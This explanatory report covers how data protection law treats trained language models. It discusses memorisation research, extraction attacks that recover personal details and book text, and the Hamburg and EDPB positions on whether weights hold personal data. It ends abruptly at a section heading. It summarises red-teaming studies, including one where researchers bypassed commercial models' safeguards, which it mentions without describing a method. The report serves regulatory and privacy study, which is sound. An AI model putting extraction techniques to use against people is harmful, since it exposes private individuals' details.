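# Data protection rulings on trained AI models and what they imply for regulating model internals

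## What model weights are and what data protection law asks of them

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about living people. It gives those people rights over the information and gives public bodies the power to enforce the rules. Legislators wrote most of it with files and databases in mind. Regulators in Europe, Canada, South Korea and the United States now also have to apply it to trained AI models, so they have to decide what the law considers a model to contain.

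Suppose a chatbot gives out details about someone, and that person asks the developer to delete their data. The developer can delete its copy of the relevant web page from its training files, but this doesn't change the model it has already trained on them. Four Canadian privacy offices met this problem when they investigated OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told the investigators that it could not currently make a trained model stop using or generating one person's information. Instead, it uses a blocklist to keep the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training runs. It does this only when it can verify that the details belong uniquely to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.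 The four offices found that OpenAI had not given people adequate means of access, correction and deletion.

### How training turns text into weights

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software cuts the input into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each one with numbers. These numbers then pass through many layers of simple calculations, which developers choose. Most of the calculations multiply the numbers by other numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, similarly describes a simple model of this type as layers, the weights on the connections between them, and the functions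 that link one layer to the next.

The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model a passage and checks how much probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is $L = -\log p$, which is zero when the model was certain of the right token and grows as *p* shrinks. For each weight *w*, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

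$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the passage is "Anna Kowalska was born in Gdańsk", and after the first five words the model gave "Gdańsk" a probability of one in ten thousand. The step raises that probability slightly. It probably also changes the probability of "Gdańsk" after many similar phrases, because the model uses the same weights for every passage. The program then moves to the next passage and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

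OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that the Canadian offices examined, in two stages. Pre-training used general text, more than 99% of which OpenAI had crawled from publicly accessible sources. Fine-tuning used a smaller dataset, including users' conversations with ChatGPT and material from human trainers, to improve the models at particular tasks such as conversation.

Once training ends, the weights have no link back to the training files, so deleting a file doesn't change the model. An engineer also can't look up Anna Kowalska in the weights, because her passage changed many weights very slightly, and many other passages changed the same weights. OpenAI relied on this when it told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that its models do not store copies of the information they learned from. That is a fair description of the file format, but a model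 with no readable copy of a passage can sometimes still reproduce it. King and Saade (2026) note in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that researchers have observed models repeating training data verbatim, which is the most visible form of memorisation. Regulators disagree about whether the weights of such models hold personal data.

### The model and the system around it

A model, such as GPT-4, consists of trained weights and their architecture. A system, such as ChatGPT, adds an interface, filters, web search and whatever else the company builds around the model. The EDPB points out that the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of a system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

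The distinction matters because companies' remedies act in different places. When OpenAI adds a name to its blocklist, it changes the system but not the weights. OpenAI now handles some correction requests through web search, which also leaves the weights unchanged. ChatGPT bases its answer on current pages it finds about the person. OpenAI has also built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other details in its pre-training data, but this can only help with models trained afterwards.

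Training a model to refuse questions about private matters is a less clear case, because it changes the weights but a refusal is poor evidence that the information is gone. King and Saade describe how further fine-tuning can break down such safeguards and bring back suppressed behaviour. Of the steps OpenAI reported to the Canadian offices, only retiring the models took the existing weights out of service (GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025).

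A regulator who types questions into ChatGPT is therefore testing a system that includes filters as well as the model. If a name does not appear in the answers, the weights may be unable to produce it, or a filter may have blocked it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters.

### What the GDPR requires

The most influential of the relevant statutes is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Identification can be indirect, for example through location data or an online identifier. The definition has no exception for public or false information.

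Information is personal if someone can be identified from it by "all the means reasonably likely to be used", whether by the organisation that holds the data or by another person. This test comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. If nobody could identify anyone by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. The EDPB applies the same test to models, and treats a model as anonymous if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant, both by direct extraction and through queries. Much of the legal argument about weights is over whose means count and how much effort is reasonable.

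The EU is considering changing its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states' governments announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they want to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, and final negotiations cannot start until it does, so the 2016 wording still applies.

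The GDPR applies to "processing", and Article 4(2) counts storage as processing. If a model holds personal data, keeping its weights on a server would therefore fall under the law, even if nobody ever queried the model. The duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data. For training, that is normally the developer. A company that later deploys the model may be a controller in its own right.

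A controller needs a lawful basis to process personal data, and Article 6 lists six. Developers that scrape the web have not asked anyone for consent, the best-known basis, so they have mostly relied on "legitimate interests" instead. The EDPB breaks this basis down into three steps. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected this use of their data.

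In Articles 15 to 17 the European Union (2016) gave individuals the rights that cause the most trouble for models:

- **Access (Article 15).** A person can ask whether a controller is processing data about them, and obtain a copy.
- **Rectification (Article 16).** A person can have inaccurate data corrected.
- **Erasure (Article 17).** A person can have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance because the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully.

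The controller normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, these rights do not apply unless the person provides further information that makes identification possible (Article 11). OpenAI's practice of acting only on verified details resembles this rule, though the Canadian offices applied different statutes.

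Unlawful processing is one of the grounds for erasure under Article 17, so a developer that had no lawful basis for training on someone's data may have to erase the data for that reason alone. The article has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research, but none for erasure that is technically difficult. Cost and available technology appear in the article only in connection with telling other controllers about an erasure request after the data have become public.

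Finally, Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles. This may be the most consequential provision for models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights and a rule that left the burden of proof with the complainant would be nearly useless. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to accept a claim that a model is anonymous only if they have received sufficient evidence for it.

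### How the law differs elsewhere

Canada has a federal private-sector privacy statute and separate provincial ones, all of which rely heavily on consent. South Korea has one general statute, the Personal Information Protection Act, and one national commission that enforces it. The United States has no general privacy statute, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has taken action against companies that misled customers about how they would use their data. King and Saade report that the FTC has demanded that such companies delete models as well as data.

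These differences can change the outcome of a case. The four Canadian offices investigated the same models together but came to different conclusions. The federal office accepted OpenAI's commitments and declared the matter "conditionally resolved". The offices of Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for scraped data and could not obtain it, so no promised improvement would satisfy their statutes. Quebec's commission left consent and retention unresolved. Under the GDPR, OpenAI could at least have argued that it had a legitimate interest.

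### Which documents count as rulings, and whom they bind

The documents that people often call "rulings" on AI models differ greatly in legal force. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | One authority | Nobody. The authority is putting forward an argument. |
| Guidance | One or more authorities | Nobody directly, but developers can see how the authority means to apply the law. |
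| EDPB opinion | The Board, by simple majority | No developer. National authorities are expected to follow it or explain why not. |
| Investigation finding | An authority such as a Canadian privacy office | Nobody, unless an order or an enforceable commitment accompanies it. |
| Settlement | An authority and a company, sometimes with a court's approval | The company that agreed to it. |
| Binding order | An authority | The company it names, unless a court sets it aside. |
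| Court judgment | A court | The parties. Lower courts may also have to follow a higher court's reading of the law. |

EDPB opinions are the hardest of these to classify by legal force. For draft decisions on certain listed subjects, EU law requires the national authority to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and an authority that declines to follow it triggers a dispute procedure in which the Board can issue a binding decision. The opinion on AI models instead answered general questions from the Irish authority, so there was no draft decision to amend. The Board wrote that authorities "should take utmost account" of its answers when they investigate. The opinion is therefore much stronger than advice, but it does not decide any individual case.

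The Board's opinion is also fairly abstract, perhaps partly because of the timetable. The Board had eight weeks, with a possible six-week extension, and used nearly all fourteen. The opinion leaves out several subjects, including the stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information.

By contrast, a national authority in the EU can issue binding orders. Under Article 58, it can require a company to honour a deletion request, order erasure, ban processing temporarily or permanently, and impose fines. The company can challenge any of these measures in court.

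In the strict sense, only court judgments set precedents, and not all of them do. When the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the GDPR, courts and authorities in every member state must follow that interpretation. An order from one national authority does not bind another authority in a different case, and a settlement with one company creates no duties for its competitors. Such orders and settlements are precedents only in the looser sense that other regulators can borrow their reasoning and developers' lawyers use them to predict what a regulator will do.

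The sources vary widely in how much reusable reasoning they contain. A company may agree in a settlement to delete a model without anyone having established that the weights held personal data, while a discussion paper may analyse that question at length but have no legal effect.

### One lead authority for cross-border cases

Most large AI services operate in every EU country, and without coordination a developer could face a separate investigation in each. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule therefore puts one lead authority in charge of a company's cross-border processing. The lead is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data processing and has the power to carry them out.

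Suppose a woman in Warsaw complains to the Polish authority about a developer whose European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish authority leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", in which they must show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights or, where applicable, to the free flow of data. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft for another two weeks. If it rejects one, it refers the case to the Board. If nobody objects, the draft binds all of them. An authority other than the lead can take urgent measures on its own only in exceptional circumstances.

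Many big American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which gives the Irish authority unusual influence. An authority in another country may hold a firm and well-argued view about model weights but have little opportunity to apply it to the largest developers. When the Irish authority put its questions to the EDPB in September 2024, it noted that the national authorities had no harmonised position on them.

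The rule helps only companies that have an establishment in the EU. The GDPR also covers a developer based entirely outside the EU if it offers its service to people there, but such a developer has no lead authority, so each national authority can proceed against it separately.

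## How much training data weights retain, and how it is measured

An authority handling a complaint about a model has to work out what the model's answers reveal about its weights. Suppose a chatbot without web access gives someone Anna Kowalska's email address. The weights may have retained the address from a page in the training data, or the model may have constructed a plausible address from her name, as it could for many people who never appeared in that data. Researchers have tried for several years to distinguish these cases, and they still disagree about how often models retain the details of private individuals.

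### Four ways a model can produce a fact about someone

The clearest case of retained training data is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training passage word for word, such as the sentence "Anna Kowalska was born in Gdańsk" and the text around it.

Factual recall is looser than verbatim memorisation. A model may give Gdańsk as a woman's birthplace however the user words the question, yet be unable to reproduce any sentence that said so. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) points out that a model can accumulate knowledge of a person from scattered mentions without memorising any of them verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) treats factual recall as a weaker form of memorisation and argues that either form can bring a model under the GDPR, which some regulators dispute.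 *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models gave the right gender and age for more than 97% of the public figures they recognised. The sample contained only well-known people, so the figure can't be applied to anyone else.

A model can also infer a fact that was never in its training data if the fact fits a pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's name and asked for the person's email address. The models sometimes answered correctly even for people who were not in the training data. For people who were in the data, roughly 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of which closely followed the owner's name.

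Finally, a model can invent a detail that happens to be true or to belong to somebody else. For example, an invented phone number can reach a real person, who may get the same unwanted calls as if the weights had retained the number, although the training data never contained it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) studied invention using academic references, which are easy to check. The study tested 38 models on requests for references across 24 topics and found that accuracy fell as the literature on a topic got smaller.

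### What makes a model retain a passage

How much of a passage the weights retain depends heavily on how often it is repeated in training. A passage that appears fifty times pushes the weights in the same direction fifty times, while unrelated passages mostly push them in other directions.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition affects what a model retains. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted four small models with the text just before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and VaultGemma 1B never reached it. VaultGemma's developers had pre-trained it with differential privacy,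 a technique that limits how much any one passage can affect the weights. There doesn't seem to be one safe number of repetitions for every model. The thresholds may also be lower than they would be for ordinary web text, because the same fine-tuning taught the models to pick out and output personal details.

A model can learn to predict an ordinary phrase from thousands of similar ones, but it can learn to predict a particular person's phone number only by memorizing it. If the number appears only once in the training data, though, training adjusts the weights to fit it only once. The details most likely to be memorized are therefore probably those that are unlike other text but repeated many times, such as a plumber's mobile number at the foot of every page of a website.

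Larger models retain more of their training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether six Pythia models, all trained on the same public data, would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from that data. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of them exactly, and the largest tested, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%.

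Smith and colleagues fitted size and frequency into one formula for the accuracy of the references:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation across 16 models. It implies that extra parameters can make up for fewer mentions. The experiment didn't test facts about people, but if the same is true of those facts, larger models will recall facts about less prominent people.

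### Extraction from a known prefix

The standard test of memorisation uses a passage the tester already has, typically 100 tokens long. The tester gives the model the first half (the prefix) and generates a continuation by taking the most probable token at each step. If the continuation matches the second half exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

This is a reasonable way to find out what the weights retain, but a poor way to find out what a stranger could learn, because a stranger normally doesn't have the fifty tokens that come before someone's address. Exact matching also misses passages that the model reproduces with small errors, such as a misplaced comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proposes a way to count these near matches with less computation. Near matches matter less for some personal data, such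 as phone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit doesn't belong to the same person.

### Probabilistic extraction

A chatbot usually doesn't take the most probable token every time. It draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A yes-or-no test hides this. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore used a measure from Hayes and colleagues, which gives the probability *q* that the model produces the exact second half of a passage in one try:

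$$q = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

Each *p* is the probability of the right token, given the prefix and the right tokens before it. Even if the model gives each of the fifty right tokens a probability of 90%, their product, *q*, is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the right tokens a probability of about 87% on average. An average that high would be extremely unusual for fifty tokens of ordinary prose that the model hadn't memorised.

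A small *q* can still matter if somebody tries often enough. The chance of failing once is 1 − *q*, so the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, provided that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Take *q* = 0.001, which is the threshold above. A thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one reproduction. For a 90% chance, *n* has to be large enough that 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.1:

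$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}302$$

A short program can submit the same prompt 2,302 times, though no ordinary user will type it that often. Nothing would then mark the one correct answer among thousands of others. A *q* of 0.001 may therefore be nearly useless for learning an unknown address, but it may be enough to confirm an address that someone already suspects.

The calculation can also overstate the difficulty. Cooper and colleagues note that other ways of choosing tokens sometimes produce a passage with a *q* of about 0.1% on the first attempt. Anyone who has the weights can calculate *q* in a single pass, without sampling answers. A tester who has only black-box access and can't see the token probabilities has to estimate *q* by prompting the model repeatedly.

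### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, without trying to recover it. The simplest version calculates the model's error on the text and classifies the text as training data if the error is unusually low. Success shows that the text influenced the weights, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which membership inference scored 0.97 on models from which the researchers could extract nothing. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is random guessing.

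The method works badly on large models. Morris and colleagues found that it gets harder as the training set grows relative to the model, and their fitted formula predicts a score of about 0.5 for modern language models. Luo and colleagues tried eight versions on passages containing email addresses and got scores between 0.50 and 0.60 on a similar scale. These scores are averages, so a method that fails on the typical passage may still succeed on one that appeared hundreds of times. Noor and colleagues also found that strong membership signals did not reliably identify the details that their models would later reproduce.

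A person who wants to know whether a developer used their data will therefore seldom get a reliable answer this way. Near-chance results also aren't good evidence that the weights hold nothing about that person.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

A model's capacity is the total amount of information it can hold about its training data. Capacity is hard to measure on ordinary text, because a model that predicts a sentence well may have memorised it or may just have learned English. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn.

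Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so each string contained 704 bits of information. After training, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes only log₂(1/*p*) bits to write down with the model's help. The saving over the whole dataset is what the model has memorised:

$$M = 704N - \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

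Here *N* is the number of strings, and the sum runs over every token in them. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, *M* rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other set-ups give different figures, evidently because the result depends on what researchers train the model to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for simple facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels.

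The estimates nevertheless help assess the claim, common in legal arguments, that a model is a compressed copy of everything in its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the size of the text. This extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the model to hold all of its data.

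Contrary to the other claim, weights are large enough to hold individual records. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which is the capacity of roughly nine parameters. Linking it to a name takes more, but a model with 8 billion parameters could still hold a very large number of such records. Capacity limits prevent a model from storing all of its training data, but they are almost no help in determining whether it has stored a particular person's number.

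Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after removing duplicates with unusual care. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages. All the apparent extraction that remained came from the models' general ability to predict text. Developers could fairly cite this as evidence that memorisation of the average passage is negligible, although real training sets contain many duplicates.

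### What researchers have extracted from books

Much of the best evidence comes from books, because researchers have the full text and can check long passages. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights) on 200 books. They calculated *q* for 100-token passages starting every ten characters in each book.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the researchers took their sample. But it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the text of the first *Harry Potter* book, it would produce the right continuation at least half the time, and the researchers got it to generate nearly the entire novel from just the first few words. It had memorised little of most other books. Less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*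 was extractable from any of the models.

A low average can therefore hide a few cases of near-complete retention. This applies to personal data as well as books, so a developer who reports that its model memorises less than 1% of its training data has not shown that the model retains no data about a given person.

To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. Failures to extract text were harder to interpret because the results depended on prefix length. From the same Llama 3.1 70B weights, they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Training choices also made a large difference between models of similar size. About 49%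 of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B.

These models had no filters or training to refuse requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could see only the models' answers, and they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less.

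Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because the experiments used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's result is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% reflects when it refused as much as what its weights retain.

The book experiments show that weights can hold long, exact passages and that safeguards can hide them. They show little about how much weights retain about private individuals, because copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, while most people's addresses appear in only a few places, if any.

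### What researchers have extracted about people

Work on personal data started with much smaller models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 using only queries, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. Ahmed and colleagues report that in 2023 Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output training data verbatim despite its safeguards. These results established that extraction was possible, including from a commercial product, but not how likely it was for any given person.

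Later researchers have tried to measure how often models reproduce personal data. In the Pythia experiment described above, the largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but only two of 61 ordinary phone numbers. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from a public web dataset. Given the 200 tokens before each item, seven open-weight models reproduced between 3.6% and 15.5% of the email addresses and between 4.6% and 16.5% of the phone numbers. GPT-J 6B had the highest rate for both. These results suggest that phone numbers are not clearly safer than email addresses, although the small Pythia sample might suggest they are.

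Nazare and colleagues then translated the prompts. Llama 3.2 3B gave 548 correct Twitter handles in English and 501 in Italian, although a web search on a sample of the translations found no sign that they had been online before. Rewording the English prompts reduced correct answers more than close translation did, typically cutting the number of correct handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original number. The models seem to have retained a link between a fairly specific context and a personal detail. A user could trigger that link in another language but would be less likely to trigger it by accident.

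Neither experiment excluded details that a model could work out from the prompt, which Luo and colleagues argue is a serious flaw. They measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the address or number. They tested three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. On average, around 90% of each correct email address was already in the prompt, and many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. On prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

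This is the best evidence that researchers have overestimated the retention of personal data. The finding probably applies to many of the email addresses in the earlier experiments, since addresses often contain names. But it comes from models that are small by current standards, and larger models retain more.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested much larger models. They used emails, made public by a regulator, from employees of Enron, the failed US energy company. To limit correct guesses, they excluded every address that followed a standard pattern based on the person's name, then sampled 200 of the rest. As a control, they added 100 invented employees with invented addresses. They gave each model only a name, and counted an address as recalled if it appeared within ten tries. They then trained the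 models further on about a thousand factual questions that contained no email addresses, and repeated the test.

| Model | Parameters | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models never produced any of the invented employees' addresses, so lucky guessing can't explain the results. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 real addresses before the extra training and 74 after it. It refused to answer equally often both times, so fewer refusals don't explain the increase. Since the extra training contained no addresses, at least 43 must already have been in the weights when the first test missed them. A regulator who had run only that test would have missed more than half of the addresses the weights were shown to hold.

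The experiment covers one type of data from one famous collection, the Enron emails. Researchers have used these emails since at least 2004, and some of the addresses may appear in the training data far more often than an ordinary person's would. Most people who might ask for erasure have details that appeared online only once or twice, and none of these experiments measured how often a very large model retains such details.

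## Whether weights hold personal data: the regulators' opposing answers

Large models retain details about some people but not others. European regulators disagree on whether this means the models' weights hold personal data in the legal sense. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority concluded that language models never store personal data. In December 2024 the EDPB concluded that some models do, and that authorities should expect evidence from any developer who claims its model does not.

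The disagreement affects anyone who handles a model. Suppose a company downloads a published model and stores it on its own server. On Hamburg's view, the company has no duties under the GDPR until someone uses the model. On the EDPB's view, the company needs a lawful basis just to store the file, unless the model is anonymous. Nolte and colleagues add that researchers would also need a lawful basis to upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face. Fines for the most serious breaches of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

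### Hamburg's argument

Germany has state data protection authorities as well as a federal one. Hamburg's is the Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI). HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* is only a discussion paper, but it argues against treating weights as personal data in more detail than any other regulator's document discussed here.

The argument starts with tokens. A typical tokenizer cuts the name in "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model does not store the full name anywhere. None of the pieces is about Mia Müller, and the model also uses them to build many other words.

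In training, the model learns how tokens relate to one another. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely in some contexts than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about a woman called Müller. In its view, training turns text into abstract mathematical relations and loses the references to particular people. When a model later produces a sentence about someone, it generates the sentence anew rather than retrieving it.

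Under the legal definition, information is personal only if it "relates to" a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union has found that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, among other things, meet this condition. HmbBfDI says that all of these have a targeted link to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while tokens and the relations between them do not. It concludes that the weights contain no information relating to Mia Müller, so there is no need to ask whether someone could identify her from them.

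That would be enough to settle the matter, but researchers had already made models reproduce personal details from their training data, so the authority added a second argument. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort, and an attack on a model might fail both tests. A match with the training data may be a coincidence, and ruling that out requires access to the data, which developers rarely publish. Attacks also take expertise and time. One research team had spent only $200 on queries, but HmbBfDI objected that this figure left out both, as well as the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards could be a crime in Germany.

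The authority concludes that storing a model is not processing and that nobody has a right of access, rectification or erasure against the weights. These rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the company to correct the output but can't ask anyone to correct the model. Developers must still comply with the GDPR when they train on personal data.

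Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, in guidance for public bodies. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results and conclusions. According to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, the authority accepted that an attacker could sometimes re-identify people from a model and said that this would be a data breach, but still did not regard the model as personal data. These statements are difficult to reconcile, because if an attacker with only the model can cause a breach of personal data, the data were presumably in the model.

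### The EDPB's test

The EDPB starts from what someone could extract from a model. It says personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer did not design the model to produce information about people. The parameters differ from the original data but may still retain the information, and someone may be able to extract it.

A model designed to give out personal data from its training set can never count as anonymous. The EDPB gives two examples: a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when a user asks about a specific person. The second example may cover more models than the Board intended. Developers of general-purpose chatbots want them to answer questions about politicians and actors, and those answers often come from training data. The Board does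 not say whether this is enough to make a chatbot's model "designed" to supply personal data. If it is, the largest models cannot count as anonymous, and no further test is needed.

Every other model has to pass the test of insignificant likelihood, which covers both extraction from the parameters and answers to queries. Several details make this test demanding:

- The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average rate of memorisation is not enough if the model has retained a few people's details.
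- Authorities should consider direct access to the model. A filter on a chatbot's answers therefore can't make the underlying model anonymous by itself.
- Personal data that a user obtains by accident count as well as data that an attacker extracts on purpose.
- The assessment has to cover people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use. It also lists as relevant factors the cost and time of identifying someone and the technology available.

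How many models could pass is disputed. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as requiring that nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them from the model, and call this "a very high bar to clear". That reading is somewhat too strict, because the three criteria come from a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, under which data that fail one of them need a thorough evaluation but are not automatically personal. But the EDPB expects AI models to need this evaluation in most cases.

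The burden of proof may matter more than the exact threshold. The EDPB says that if an authority can't confirm from a developer's documentation that the measures to make a model anonymous were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority would not need to extract anyone's details first. Under Hamburg's approach, the developer would have nothing to demonstrate about the weights.

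### Where the two positions conflict

The authorities agree on most of the technical facts. The EDPB accepts that models usually contain parameters that represent probabilistic relationships, not records that anyone could isolate. But it rejects the conclusions Hamburg draws from this, as the table shows.

| Premise of HmbBfDI | Position of the EDPB |
|---|---|
| Training turns text into numbers and loses the references to individuals. | The numbers may retain the original information. |
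| Information is personal only if it has a targeted link to someone. | Information can relate to someone even if its encoding hides the link. |
| A model creates its answers and does not retrieve them. | Data that someone can obtain from the model count, even if the model inferred them statistically and they are inaccurate. |
| Reproducing training data typically takes a targeted attack. | Reasonable means are sometimes enough, and users can obtain personal data by accident. |
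| An attack may be illegal, and illegal means don't count. | No direct answer, but authorities should consider unintended access, reuse and disclosure. |
| No language model stores personal data. | Authorities must assess each model. |

Hamburg's argument about illegal attacks holds up best. Both authorities rely on the same paragraph of *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment about IP addresses. In that paragraph, the Court of Justice held that a person is not identifiable if the law prohibits the identification or if it would take disproportionate effort, so that the risk is in reality insignificant. HmbBfDI uses the two conditions, while the EDPB uses the word "insignificant" and does not explain how an authority should treat a method that would be a crime. But the argument helps a developer only if the model's personal data can't be extracted legally, and it fails if an ordinary question produces someone's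 address.

### Whether the form of storage matters

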